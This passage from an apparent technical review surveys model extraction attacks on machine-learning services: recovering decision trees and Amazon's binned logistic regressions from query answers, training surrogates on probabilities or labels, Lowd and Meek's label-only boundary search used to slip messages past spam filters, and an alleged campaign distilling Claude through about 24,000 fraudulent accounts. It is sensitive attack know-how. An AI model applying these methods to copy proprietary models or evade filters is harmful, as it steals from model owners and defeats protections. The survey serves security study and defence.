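| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% / 100% | 29,609 | 100% / 100% |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% / 86.40% | 4,013 | 100% / 100% |
| GSS Survey | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 99.98% / 99.61% | 2,752 | 100% / 99.65% |
| Email Importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.13% / 99.90% | 4,081 | 99.81% / 99.99% |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% / 100% | 21,808 | 99.70% / 100% |
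| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% / 100% | 1,150 | 100% / 100% |
| Medical Cover | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 100% / 100% | 1,788 | 100% / 100% |
| Bitcoin Price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100% / 100% | 7,390 | 100% / 100% |

The attack fully recovered four trees using only complete inputs, and for these, partial inputs cut the number of queries by a factor of 1.5 to 4.3. The steak tree took slightly more queries with partial inputs, but only because the attack now reached the leaves it had missed with complete inputs alone.

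Tramèr and colleagues were surprised that the top-down method coped so well with duplicate names. It probably did so because it compares interior nodes, which cover many more training records than leaves and so are less likely to share a confidence value. The "fields" list would also help distinguish two nodes with the same name. Sander and colleagues found the same ordering on ten newly trained BigML trees. Confidence values made path-finding considerably more accurate and efficient, and partial inputs improved it further.

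Tramèr and colleagues also used the German Credit tree for their live test on BigML. They offered it for sale as a closed model from one account and extracted it from another. BigML's public gallery gave them the number of features, their types and their ranges. Two of the 26 leaves shared a name, but both methods still recovered an exact description of every path. The top-down attack took 631 seconds, compared with 1,030 seconds for the attack with complete inputs. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting for BigML, which took about half a second per query. The attacker can't shorten the wait by sending one large batch, because each query depends on earlier answers.

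### Forests and boosted trees

Many models in use combine a large number of trees. A random forest averages the predictions of trees trained on different samples of the data, and gradient boosting adds up the outputs of a sequence of small trees. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that such ensembles would resist extraction better than single trees, but they didn't test any.

Path-finding needs an answer that identifies a single leaf, so it doesn't carry over to tree ensembles, whose scores combine one leaf from every tree. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) note this limitation for random forests in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*. If the score is precise enough, it will still change when any one of the trees switches to another leaf, so a line search can find thresholds. But with ten features and nine thresholds on each, the ensemble can divide the input space into as many as ten billion regions,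 too many to visit one by one. In some forests, many regions would also share the same score. If 100 trees each cast a vote and the service reports the share for "yes", there are only 101 possible scores.

Ensembles may still be vulnerable when a service returns scores. An attacker might exploit the fact that the score is a sum, or settle for a copy trained on the service's answers. But the query counts for single trees are a poor guide to how many queries a forest would take.

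Khouna and colleagues extracted forests exactly, but their attack uses a more informative kind of answer, the counterfactual explanation. This is a description of what would have changed the decision, for example that the bank would have approved the loan at a slightly higher income. The attack assumes a service that returns the nearest input with a different label and restricts its search to any box of inputs the attacker specifies.

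The attacker starts with a box that covers the whole input space and queries the service at its centre. In the paper's example, the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual, the nearest input with a different label, is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature differs, so the attacker splits the box at 0.4 on that feature and repeats the process in each part. When the service finds no counterfactual in a box, every input in the box has the same label, and the box becomes a leaf of the copied tree.

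The number of trees in the model doesn't matter, because a single tree, possibly a very large one, can represent any ensemble of this kind. The copy provably gives the same labels as the original. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of splits on each feature. This growth is unavoidable for a model whose regions alternate like the squares of a chessboard. For forests trained on the COMPAS data set, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes, presumably because the trees in a large forest repeat one another.

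On single trees, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. The two counts aren't really comparable, though, because for each counterfactual the service must solve an optimisation problem and return a point on the decision boundary. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *CUTPURSE* that deployed explanation services rarely accept the restricted searches this attack relies on. An owner who offers counterfactuals should still treat them as a separate and serious risk.

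### Amazon's hidden encodings

In 2016 Amazon's service used logistic regression, which is easy to solve for, but by default it transformed the features first. It gave each category its own zero-or-one column, and it sorted numeric values into bins. Amazon chose the bin edges so that each bin held an equal share of the training data, and gave each bin a coefficient of its own. For a two-class model, the raw score was therefore

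$$z = \beta + \sum_i w_{i,\,\text{bin}(x_i)}.$$

An attacker who doesn't know the bin edges can't tell which coefficients an answer contains. But along each numeric feature, the score stays constant within a bin and jumps at the edge, as a tree's output does. Tramèr and colleagues could therefore locate the edges with the same line search they used in path-finding. Amazon's 16 significant digits helped, since two bins would hardly ever give exactly the same score.

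An attacker could recover the coefficients by leaving fields blank. When a client omitted a feature, Amazon set all of that feature's columns to zero, a combination no complete input could produce. A query with every field blank therefore had a raw score equal to the offset $\beta$, and a query with only one field filled in had a raw score of $\beta + w_{i,j}$. Subtracting $\beta$ from each one-field score gave the coefficient $w_{i,j}$.

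Amazon did not document how its service treated categories or missing values. Tramèr and colleagues guessed both and confirmed their guesses by checking whether the resulting copies matched the service.

On the Adult data, with income as the label, finding the bins and solving for the model took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. Smaller models on the Circles and Iris data took 278 and 644 queries. Every copy agreed with its original on all tested inputs. The Adult model would have needed only 109 queries if the client had prepared the features itself, so hiding the encoding raised the number of queries about fourteenfold but did not prevent the attack. The bin edges also reveal information about the private training data, because they are quantiles of it.

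An attacker with similar data may be able to estimate such bin edges without querying the service. Magara and colleagues studied LIME, a tool that explains individual predictions and by default cuts each numeric feature at the quartiles of some background data. Attackers who used the service's cut points to choose queries produced copies with up to 41 percentage points more agreement, but attackers who computed the cut points from their own data did about equally well. An estimate is less useful for equation-solving, because any input that falls between the estimated edge and the true one goes into the wrong bin and produces a false equation. The attacker would still want a short line search to correct the estimate.

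Other transformations vary in how much they hide. Scaling a numeric feature doesn't hinder the attack, because the attacker can solve for a model whose weights include the scaling. Tramèr and colleagues expected that attackers could also work out columns that combine several features and text features such as word counts, but didn't test this.

### What refusing partial inputs achieves

Wang and colleagues left partial inputs out of their experiments because few other services support them and an owner can easily turn them off.

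Refusing incomplete inputs would change the Amazon attack very little, because an attacker who only wants predictions doesn't need the individual coefficients. Tramèr and colleagues write that complete inputs make it difficult to build a system of equations with a single solution, which is true for those coefficients. But the attacker can pick one complete input as a baseline and move one feature at a time into each of its other bins. Each change in the raw score is the difference between two coefficients, and adding the right differences to the baseline score gives the score of any other complete input. With two features of ten bins each, this takes 19 queries, while isolating every coefficient with blank fields takes 21. The line searches for the bin edges also work with complete inputs.

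For decision trees, refusing partial inputs meant that extraction took a few times more queries, but did not prevent it. Trees with many duplicate leaf names were better protected, since the extracted copies contained errors. It would be unwise to rely on this, because duplicates are a by-product of very small leaves, and a copy that agrees with the original on 92% of inputs is good enough for someone who wants to get past a filter.

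An owner who needs to accept blank fields can get much of the same benefit by replacing each blank with, for example, the feature's average. The service then returns only answers that some complete input would also produce, so the attacker never sees an interior node or an isolated coefficient. In 2016, BigML's logistic regression instead gave missing values their own coefficients. This adds unknowns to the equations but keeps them linear, so the attacker needs at most about one more query per feature.

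Withholding confidence values and refusing partial inputs protect regression trees least. Their predictions are numbers that usually differ from leaf to leaf, so a prediction alone can identify the leaf, and path-finding still works. Under both restrictions, Sander and colleagues used 28,088 queries to fully recover a 158-leaf tree that predicts the energy use of household appliances. A regression tree with 235 leaves and 144 features was too large for the attack, which ran past their one-hour limit. The best copy it had produced by then agreed with the original on only 3% of inputs.

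## When the attacker does not know the model class

Hiding the model class, as Google did in 2016, is weak protection. Equation-solving requires knowing the formula that produces the answers, and path-finding works only on trees, but there are usually only a few plausible model classes, so the attacker can try them all. An attacker who doesn't need the parameters can instead train a surrogate, a model that imitates the original's answers and may belong to a different class.

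### Trying several classes on the same answers

Tramèr and colleagues call the trial-and-error method extract-and-test. The attacker sends one set of queries and divides the answers into two parts. The attacker uses the first part to build one copy of the model for each candidate class, then compares each copy's predictions with the held-out answers in the second part and keeps the class whose copy matches. If no copy matches, the right class wasn't among the candidates.

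With equation-solving, trying ten model classes takes more computing than trying one, but no more queries, because the attack works with almost any inputs and the same answers can be reused for each class. Path-finding chooses each query based on earlier answers, so extracting a tree would need its own queries. But a batch of random queries would probably be enough to recognise a tree, because a tree has at most one confidence value per leaf and the values soon start to repeat.

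A few answers can distinguish even closely related model classes, such as softmax and one-vs-rest regression. Suppose a model with one feature gives class A a raw score of $2x$ and class B a raw score of 0. Under softmax, $\ln p_A - \ln p_B$ rises in equal steps, with values of 0, 2 and 4 at $x = 0, 1, 2$. Under one-vs-rest, the values are 0, 0.57 and 0.67. Other classes don't affect this difference. If the service used one-vs-rest and the attacker assumed softmax, the attacker would expect 1.13 for the third value after seeing the first two, and the actual 0.67 would make the mistake obvious.

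If the service returns only labels, the attacker can't tell these two model classes apart, because both choose the label with the highest raw score. That doesn't protect the owner, since a copy from either class can give the same labels.

In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues used extract-and-test to check their guesses about how Amazon encoded categories and handled missing inputs. The results also indicated that Amazon used softmax regression and BigML used one-vs-rest regression.

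An attacker can also search for unknown hyperparameters by trying the usual values in turn. Tramèr and colleagues did this for support vector machines with an RBF kernel, whose free parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Using only labels and their largest query budgets, which averaged 2,050 queries, they found a suitable $\gamma$ and produced copies that agreed with the originals on over 99% of inputs.

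### The price of a wrong guess

An attacker who does not know the model class could fall back on a neural network, since a network with one hidden layer and enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Tramèr and colleagues tested this fallback on their softmax model of the census data. They had already copied that model with no mismatched labels by assuming the right class and sending 530 queries, one per parameter.

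This time they built the copy as a network with 1,000 hidden units and 111,005 parameters, and trained it on ten times as many queries, 5,300. Its labels matched the original's 99.5% of the time, and its probabilities were off by about $10^{-2}$, compared with less than $10^{-7}$ for the softmax copy.

The number of equations largely explains the gap. Each answer contains four independent probabilities and so provides four equations. The softmax copy had 2,120 equations for 530 unknowns, while the network had only 21,200 for 111,005. Many different networks could satisfy all 21,200 equations and still disagree on other inputs, and the answers did not show which of them was closest to the original.

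A standard argument from learning theory makes the same point for labels. Suppose the attacker considers a class of $|H|$ possible models and picks one that agrees with the service on $m$ random queries. A model that is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs passes all $m$ checks with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any such model in the class passes is therefore at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

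$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

If a model has $k$ parameters of $b$ bits each, the class contains at most $2^{bk}$ models, and $\ln|H|$ grows in proportion to $k$. The network would therefore need roughly 209 times as many queries as the softmax model for the same guarantee. This bound is a worst case, and the experiment came close to a full match with far fewer queries. The bound explains why a more general class needs more data, but it is not a useful estimate of how many queries an attacker would have to buy.

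How much the wrong guess matters depends on the attacker's aim. The attempt failed as parameter extraction, because none of the network's 111,005 parameters is a weight of the original model. But a customer trying to avoid fees would hardly notice that the two models disagree 0.5% of the time. The test covered only one small model with 105 features, and approximating a larger or more irregular model could be much harder.

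### Inferring settings from outputs

The class of a neural network includes the number of layers, their widths, and the function each unit applies. There are too many combinations to try each one, so researchers have looked for ways to infer these details directly, starting with hyperparameters.

Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, attacked ridge regression, logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks, and included Amazon's service in their tests. Ridge regression, a linear model that predicts a number, shows the idea most simply. Training looks for weights $w$ that minimise $\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and targets. At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

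$$\lambda w = X^{\top}(y - Xw).$$

An attacker who already has the training data and the weights can solve this for the regularisation coefficient $\lambda$, which may help them train a similar model. Keeping $\lambda$ secret does not protect the weights, because the attacker must already have them to solve for $\lambda$.

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) describes how an attacker can infer a network's architecture, optimiser and other settings from its outputs alone. The attacker trains many networks that differ in these settings, sends them all the same sequence of images, and trains a metamodel to predict the settings from the outputs. The attacker then sends the same images to the target and feeds its outputs to the metamodel. The metamodel identified the architecture family of ImageNet classifiers (networks trained on a large public collection of photographs)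 with high accuracy, and it could still infer settings when the target returned only a single label. Knowing the family also made it easier to construct inputs that the target misclassified.

However, the attacker has to train the collection on the same data as the target. *DREAM* (2023) points out that outsiders can rarely get this data, especially on public machine-learning platforms, and proposes a metamodel that can work across different kinds of data. In a later version, *DREAM* (2024), a separate component converts the outputs into features that depend less on the training data, and the metamodel predicts from those features. The attacker still needs data whose classes overlap with the target's.

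These methods recover a description of the network but not its weights. That can be a useful first step, since exact attacks on deep networks generally assume a known architecture. An attacker who can get physically close to the hardware has another option. According to Jagielski and colleagues, Batina and others extracted networks of almost any depth by monitoring a microprocessor's power use.

### Surrogates trained on probabilities

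An attacker who does not know the model class can still train a surrogate by collecting inputs, querying the service for its answers, and fitting any convenient kind of model to the resulting pairs. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) tested this on image classifiers with an attacker who did not know the training data, the model's internals or what its output classes meant. Random images from an unrelated source were enough to train a good copy, and the copy could use a different architecture from the original. According to the paper's abstract, a reasonable copy of the model behind a popular image-analysis API cost as little as \$30.

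In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack on five classifiers. They sent each one 100,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a copy on the full lists of probabilities the classifier returned.

| Task | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech, 256 classes) | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Bird species (200 classes) | 77.2% | 70.9% |
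| Eye disease from retina images (5 classes) | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs (43 classes) | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10, 10 classes) | 94.6% | 88.2% |

These figures measure how well each model does its task. They don't measure how often the two models agree, but they limit how often they can. On CIFAR-10, the copy and the original are both right, and so agree, on at least 82.8% of the test images, and they can agree on at most 93.6%. On the retina images, they can agree on at most 82.4%.

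The conditions favoured the attacker, because each original and its copy started from the same kind of network, pre-trained on ImageNet, and the query images also came from ImageNet. Atli and colleagues found that the attack worked less well when the copy had a different architecture, when the service returned only labels, or when the queries were less varied. It could work better if the attacker had images from the same source as the original's training data. A survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports, however, that a mismatch in architecture did little harm as long as both networks were pre-trained.

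Jagielski and colleagues attacked a much larger model, an image classifier with 193 million parameters trained on a billion Instagram images. When they queried it with the whole public ImageNet training set, about 1.3 million photographs, the better of two copies reached 94.26% top-five accuracy and 96.24% top-five agreement with the original. When the service returned only the five highest of its 1,000 probabilities, the figures were 94.21% and 95.85%, so hiding the other 995 made very little difference.

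The baseline in that experiment, a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's own labels without any queries, already had 93.70% accuracy and 95.11% agreement. Two models that are good at the same task will agree most of the time, even if neither was copied from the other. An owner who sees a surrogate with 96% agreement should therefore compare it with what the attacker could have built without the service. The service's answers added about one percentage point here, but they might add far more where no labelled public data exist.

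Attackers can also need fewer queries if they train on images they never send to the API. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, a method that guesses labels for unlabelled images and includes them in training. On CIFAR-10, 250 queries with MixMatch gave 88.79% agreement with the original model, whereas ordinary training needed 4,000 to reach 87.37%. The test made the generous assumption that the attacker had all of the original model's training images, without their labels.

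More queries and better training don't make a surrogate an exact copy. To find the limit, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the details of the training setup, on a data set of small clothing images. Even when the copy also started from the same random weights and was trained on the data in the same order, it agreed with the original on only 93.7% of test images. Tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic were enough to make the two training runs diverge. On uniformly random inputs, agreement was 65.7%. Equation-solving on a softmax model has no such limit, because it recovers the function itself and not only its behaviour on familiar inputs.

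### Surrogates trained on labels

Probabilities help train a surrogate because they show which other classes came close. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. They cite six papers that compared probabilities with labels alone, and all six found that probabilities gave better copies. In their own experiments, which used only labels, they trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked each with 180 combinations of architecture, data, number of queries and query strategy.

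The table below shows how often each copy agreed with the original on test images after 45,000 queries, when the attacker had the original's training images. SimpleNet has about 5 million parameters and ResNet-34 has about 21 million. Both ResNet copies were pre-trained on ImageNet.

| Copy | SimpleNet original | ResNet-34 original, trained from scratch | ResNet-34 original, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
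| SimpleNet | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| ResNet-34 | 91.95% | 93.50% | 96.84% |

Knowing the architecture helped the attacker little. When the original was the pre-trained ResNet-34, a copy using the smaller ResNet-18 scored only 1.4 percentage points lower than one using ResNet-34. When the original was SimpleNet, the SimpleNet copy was the worst of the three. With only 1,000 queries, ResNet-18 copies did better than ResNet-34 copies for every original, including the two ResNet-34s. Pre-training probably explains more of the differences than architecture does, since at 1,000 queries the SimpleNet copies reached only 48% to 51%, while the ResNet copies reached 79% to 83%.

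The copies mostly learned what the originals got right. The ResNet-34 copy of the pre-trained ResNet-34 matched 98.18% of the original's correct predictions but only 51.40% of its mistakes. More accurate models are therefore easier to copy closely, which is a problem for owners because these models are also the most worth stealing. Oliynyk and colleagues describe the original's accuracy as a limit on agreement, but their results show a strong tendency rather than a strict limit. The ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet agreed with the original 91.95% of the time, slightly above the original's accuracy of 91.76%.

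That same copy was 96.29% accurate, well above the original. Pre-training must have helped, and the original presumably gave mostly correct labels for images it had trained on. For someone who wants a working classifier, this copy is better than the original, even though some other copies matched their originals more closely.

The choice of query images affected agreement more than the choice of architecture. ResNet-18 copies agreed with the pre-trained original 95.44% of the time when trained using the original training images as queries, 91.76% with other photographs of the same ten classes, and 74.00% with images from a generator. An attacker with only generated images might not notice the lower agreement, because the copy trained on them agreed with the original on 97.50% of held-out images from the same generator. Extract-and-test has the same weakness, because held-out answers measure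 agreement only on the kind of input the attacker sent.

Removing probabilities makes surrogates worse, but other advantages can make up for it. With 5,000 labels, the pre-trained ResNet copies agreed with their originals on 86% to 91% of test images. Jagielski and colleagues, using probabilities and ordinary training, got 87% from 4,000 queries on the same data set. The two studies used different originals and copies, so comparing them doesn't measure how much probabilities help. But the results suggest that an owner can't rely on label-only access to keep a surrogate below any particular level of agreement.

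Researchers still use these methods as standard attacks. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses two of them, Knockoff Nets and plain training on returned probabilities, and examines the resulting surrogates as members of a "Rashomon set", a collection of models that perform about equally well despite having different parameters. It generates 5,000 variants of each surrogate at each of ten settings by randomly switching off a small share of the network's units.

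### Imitating language models from their text

The largest reported surrogate campaigns target language models, which answer in text. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely do it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese AI companies distilled Claude, Anthropic's language model, without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

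The prompts focused on coding, the use of software tools, and reasoning. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces training examples that include the reasoning as well as the answer. Others had it grade responses against a set of criteria, so that its grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Someone building a surrogate can switch targets like this because the method doesn't depend on the target's architecture.

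Fortune (2026) reported the statement as an allegation. The evidence comes from Anthropic itself and consists of network addresses, account metadata, and in some cases confirmation from industry partners. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with the three companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. It says it is highly confident about who was responsible, but it gives no measurement of how closely any resulting model matches Claude and does not claim that anyone recovered Claude's parameters. The attack it describes uses written responses, so withholding token probabilities would not stop it.

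## Simple models when only labels are returned

An attacker who sees nothing but labels can still recover almost all of a linear classifier, by looking for points on the boundary between its two classes. The raw score there is zero, so each boundary point gives an equation in the parameters, much as a confidence value would:

$$w \cdot x + \beta = 0.$$

Finding the equation takes more queries with labels alone than with confidence values, because each boundary point requires a line search of ten or twenty queries. Lowd and Meek published an attack of this kind in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), eleven years before Tramèr and colleagues solved for parameters from confidence values.

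### Finding the boundary of a linear classifier

The earlier logistic regression has weights 2 and −1 and an offset of 0.5. If both features range from −1 to 1, the attacker can start by querying the origin, which returns "yes". The next query, (−1, 0), returns "no", so the boundary crosses the first axis somewhere between −1 and 0. Halving this interval ten times narrows it to a width of less than 0.001, around −0.25. On the second axis, (0, 1) returns "no", and ten more halvings place the boundary near 0.5.

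Putting (−0.25, 0) into the equation gives $w_1 = 4\beta$, and putting in (0, 0.5) gives $w_2 = -2\beta$, so the two weights and the offset are in the ratio 4 : −2 : 1, or 2 : −1 : 0.5. The label at the origin was "yes", so $\beta$ is positive. Without that label, the attacker would know where the boundary was but not which side of it was "yes".

The searches took 11 queries on each axis and the origin took one, for a total of 23, compared with three when the service returned confidence values. Trying the wrong end of an axis first adds one query. The ratios are accurate to within about 0.4%, and each further query per axis halves the error.

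The axes don't always cross the boundary. If the offset were 2.5, every query along either axis would return "yes", although (−1, 1) would still return "no". Lowd and Meek avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker already has one input from each class. The attacker starts from the "yes" input and changes its features one at a time to match the "no" input. The label must flip within $d$ queries. The inputs just before and after the flip differ in a single feature, so that feature has a non-zero weight, and the direction of the change gives its sign.

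The attacker uses this feature as the unit of measurement and treats its weight as 1 or −1. The attacker finds the boundary along it with a line search, then steps back by one unit, so that the score is one short of "yes". For every other feature, the attacker measures how far it must move to flip the label. In the example, with the first feature as the unit, the second feature must fall by 2, so its weight is −1/2.

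The attacker doesn't know how far to move a feature, so the search keeps increasing the step until the label changes and then repeatedly halves the interval. A feature with a tiny weight has to move very far to change the label, so the attacker sets a cut-off and treats any weight below it as zero. Lowd and Meek prove that this procedure finds each weight to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. The number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$ and of the ratio between the weights. Computers store weights with a finite number of digits, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ gives the ratios exactly.

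### Yes-or-no features and spam filters

A line search needs a feature that can vary smoothly. If every feature is either present or absent, like a word in an email, the attacker can't approach the boundary in ever smaller steps. Lowd and Meek show that deciding whether a given feature can change the label is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A feature with a small weight can change the label only if some combination of the other features brings the score to within that weight of the boundary. Finding such a combination can be as hard as choosing numbers from a list of integers so that they add up to a given total.

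Returning only labels makes it hard to recover a model's parameters, but it doesn't necessarily stop an attacker from copying its predictions. If a feature never changes a label, a copy that ignores that feature can match the model's labels just as well.

Returning only labels didn't protect the spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked. Their attacker wanted to get a message through with as few changed words as possible and didn't need a complete copy of the filter. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and gave the attacker a list of 1,000 common English words. Against a maximum-entropy filter, which is a form of logistic regression, the median successful run used about 10,000 queries and changed 12 words, roughly 11% more than the smallest number that would have worked. Against a naive Bayes filter, the medians were 25,000 queries and 34 words. These medians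 exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the label. Across all the word lists, that happened in 27.6% of runs against the maximum-entropy filter and 16.3% against naive Bayes.

### What labels leave undetermined

Labels can't determine the scale of the parameters, because every boundary equation has zero on its right-hand side. Weights of 20 and −10 with an offset of 5 would give the same labels as the original example, but the confidence value at the origin would be 0.993 instead of 0.622. The scale determines how sharply the probability rises as an input crosses the boundary.

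A single confidence value would reveal the scale. An attacker who learned that the model's confidence at the origin is 0.622 could compute the raw score there, 0.5, which equals the offset, and then use the ratios to calculate the weights. An owner who removes confidence values from the API but prints one beside a sample input in the documentation therefore still reveals the scale. An attacker with some labelled records could also approximate the scale by choosing the value that makes the model's probabilities best fit the real outcomes.

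The scale matters to anyone who needs the model's probabilities, such as a lender who sets interest rates from the predicted probability of default, or an attacker whose membership test relies on confidence values. A spammer doesn't need it, nor does a customer who only wants free labels.

With more than two classes, adding the same weight vector and offset to every class changes neither the labels nor the softmax probabilities, so an attacker can't recover that addition from either. The five-class census model had 530 parameters, 106 per class, and its probabilities determine the $4 \times 106 = 424$ differences between classes. Labels can determine the same differences up to one common factor. Withholding a softmax model's probabilities therefore hides only that factor, however many features and classes the model has.

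Returning only labels hides a little more about one-vs-rest models, because their probabilities do depend on the shared weight vector and offset. For a model of the same size, labels leave 107 numbers undetermined instead of one, though none of them affects the predicted label.

Both counts assume that every class has the highest score on at least one valid input. If a rare class never does, an attacker can learn from the labels only that its score is always below some other class's. With probabilities, the attacker could still have recovered its weights.

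### How many labels the parameters require

Labels can determine nearly all of a linear model, but each one supplies very little information. With $K$ possible labels, $q$ answers can form at most $K^q$ different sequences. An attacker who follows a fixed procedure produces the same copy whenever the sequence is the same, so $q$ queries can lead to at most $K^q$ different copies. Distinguishing $2^B$ possible models therefore requires

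$$q \ge \frac{B}{\log_2 K}.$$

The largest two-class model in the 2016 experiments had 112 features and 113 parameters, so labels could determine 112 ratios between parameters. Suppose the attacker wants each ratio to 20 bits, or about six decimal digits, and has no prior information about the ratios. The attacker then needs 2,240 bits in total. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so this takes at least 2,240 queries.

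Line searches come close to this minimum. Each step halves the interval that could contain the boundary, so "yes" and "no" are about equally likely and the answer provides nearly a full bit. A query far from the boundary provides much less, because the attacker could usually have predicted the answer. With confidence values, the attacker needs the same total amount of information, but each query provides more of it. At 20 bits each, 113 values provide 2,260 bits.

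The 2,240 figure is a minimum for this precision, but a useful copy can have much cruder weights and still agree with the original on 99% of inputs. An attacker who has trained a similar model on similar data also starts with a good guess, so there are fewer possibilities to eliminate. The minimum therefore depends on how many models are possible and how precisely the attacker must tell them apart.

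The bound also doesn't establish that 2,240 queries, or any other number, would be enough. For example, suppose a model has 17 yes-or-no features and returns "yes" for exactly one combination of them. Specifying that combination takes 17 bits, but each "no" eliminates only one combination, so an attacker may need up to 131,071 queries to find it. With ten classes, the formula allows 3.3 bits per answer, but usually only two labels are possible near a boundary, so a query there still gives at most about one bit.

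For a linear model, the minimum is no great obstacle in practice. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 2,240 queries would have cost \$1.12.

### Retraining on labels

Lowd and Meek's method applies to linear boundaries between two classes. For other models, Tramèr and colleagues trained a model of the same type on the labels the service returned, hoping that if it fitted those labels, its boundaries would also be nearly the same as the original's. They compared three ways of choosing the queries.

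Uniform retraining chooses all its inputs at random in advance, so it wastes queries where the label is already obvious. Suppose a model has one feature and its label changes from "no" to "yes" at some threshold. Locating the threshold to within 0.1% of the range takes around 1,000 random queries, but only ten if each query halves the remaining range. The same gap appears with more features. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) summarises the theory for a linear boundary over $d$ features. Learning the boundary to error $\varepsilon$ takes a number of random examples roughly proportional to $d/\varepsilon$, but under suitable conditions a learner who chooses which examples to label needs only about $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$.

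Line-search retraining uses repeated halving to find inputs near the boundary, then trains the copy on all the inputs it has queried. Unlike Lowd and Meek's attack, it doesn't depend on the shape of the boundary.

In adaptive retraining, the attacker uses the current copy of the model to choose the next queries. With a budget of 1,000 queries and ten rounds, the attacker would first send 100 random inputs and train a copy on the answers. In each later round, the attacker finds 100 inputs along the copy's boundary, where it is least certain, sends them to the service and retrains on everything collected so far. Finding these inputs uses no queries because the search runs on the attacker's machine. The attacker can also send each round as one batch, whereas in a line search they have to wait for each answer before choosing the next query.

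On two-class logistic regressions, adaptive retraining was the best of the three. With few queries, it also beat Lowd and Meek's attack, which works well only when it has enough queries to search along every feature. With that many queries, Lowd and Meek's attack was clearly the most efficient. It took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, fifty times as many as solving equations from confidence values.

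The table gives the average number of queries for the retraining attacks in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments.

| Original model | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 827 | Over 99% |
| Softmax regression | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 108,200 | 99.16% on test inputs, 98.24% on uniform inputs |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 2,050 | Over 99% |

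The logistic regressions had 41 parameters on average, so 827 queries is about 20 per parameter. A model's owner can multiply its number of parameters by 20 to estimate roughly how many queries an attacker would need to make a copy that is right 99% of the time.

Hiding the feature encoding offered little protection here. When the service converted categories into zero-or-one columns itself, attackers could no longer run Lowd and Meek's line searches on those columns. Adaptive retraining still worked about as well as before, because it needs valid inputs near the boundary but doesn't need to change one column at a time.

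For softmax models, Tramèr and colleagues used up to 100 queries per parameter, or 65,000 for the ten-class digits model. Adaptive retraining again did best. Line-search retraining did no better than random queries, possibly because it had to split its searches among the boundaries between several pairs of classes. They estimated that an attack without the probabilities needs 100 times as many queries. For the digits model, it needs 1,000 times as many as the logarithm shortcut, which takes 65. Even so, 26,000 queries would have cost \$13 at Google's minimum price, a small expense for someone trying to evade an intrusion detector.

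Small networks were harder to copy. Line searches and adaptive retraining worked little better than random queries, perhaps because an early copy's boundary was wrong in too many places to help choose later queries. With 100 queries per parameter, the copies still disagreed with the originals on 0.84% of test inputs, whereas attackers who saw probabilities got below 0.1% with a twentieth as many queries. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attack with more queries would cost less than paying for predictions. An attacker who wanted a deep network's exact parameters would use different methods, which follow the bends in its boundary.

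### Support vector machines

Basic support vector machines don't produce probabilities, so a service that offers one may already return only labels. A linear support vector machine has the same kind of boundary as logistic regression, so Lowd and Meek's attack works on it directly.

Tramèr and colleagues extended the attack to polynomial kernels by replacing the original features with polynomial terms. With two features and a quadratic kernel, the boundary is curved in $x_1$ and $x_2$ but flat in the five quantities $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$. The attacker can treat these as the features of a linear model and solve for its five weights and offset, up to a common scale factor.

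Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the attacker can't set the five quantities independently, because no input has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1^2 = 4$. A search that changes one quantity while holding the others fixed would therefore require inputs that don't exist. The attacker has to find boundary points using actual inputs and then solve the resulting equations.

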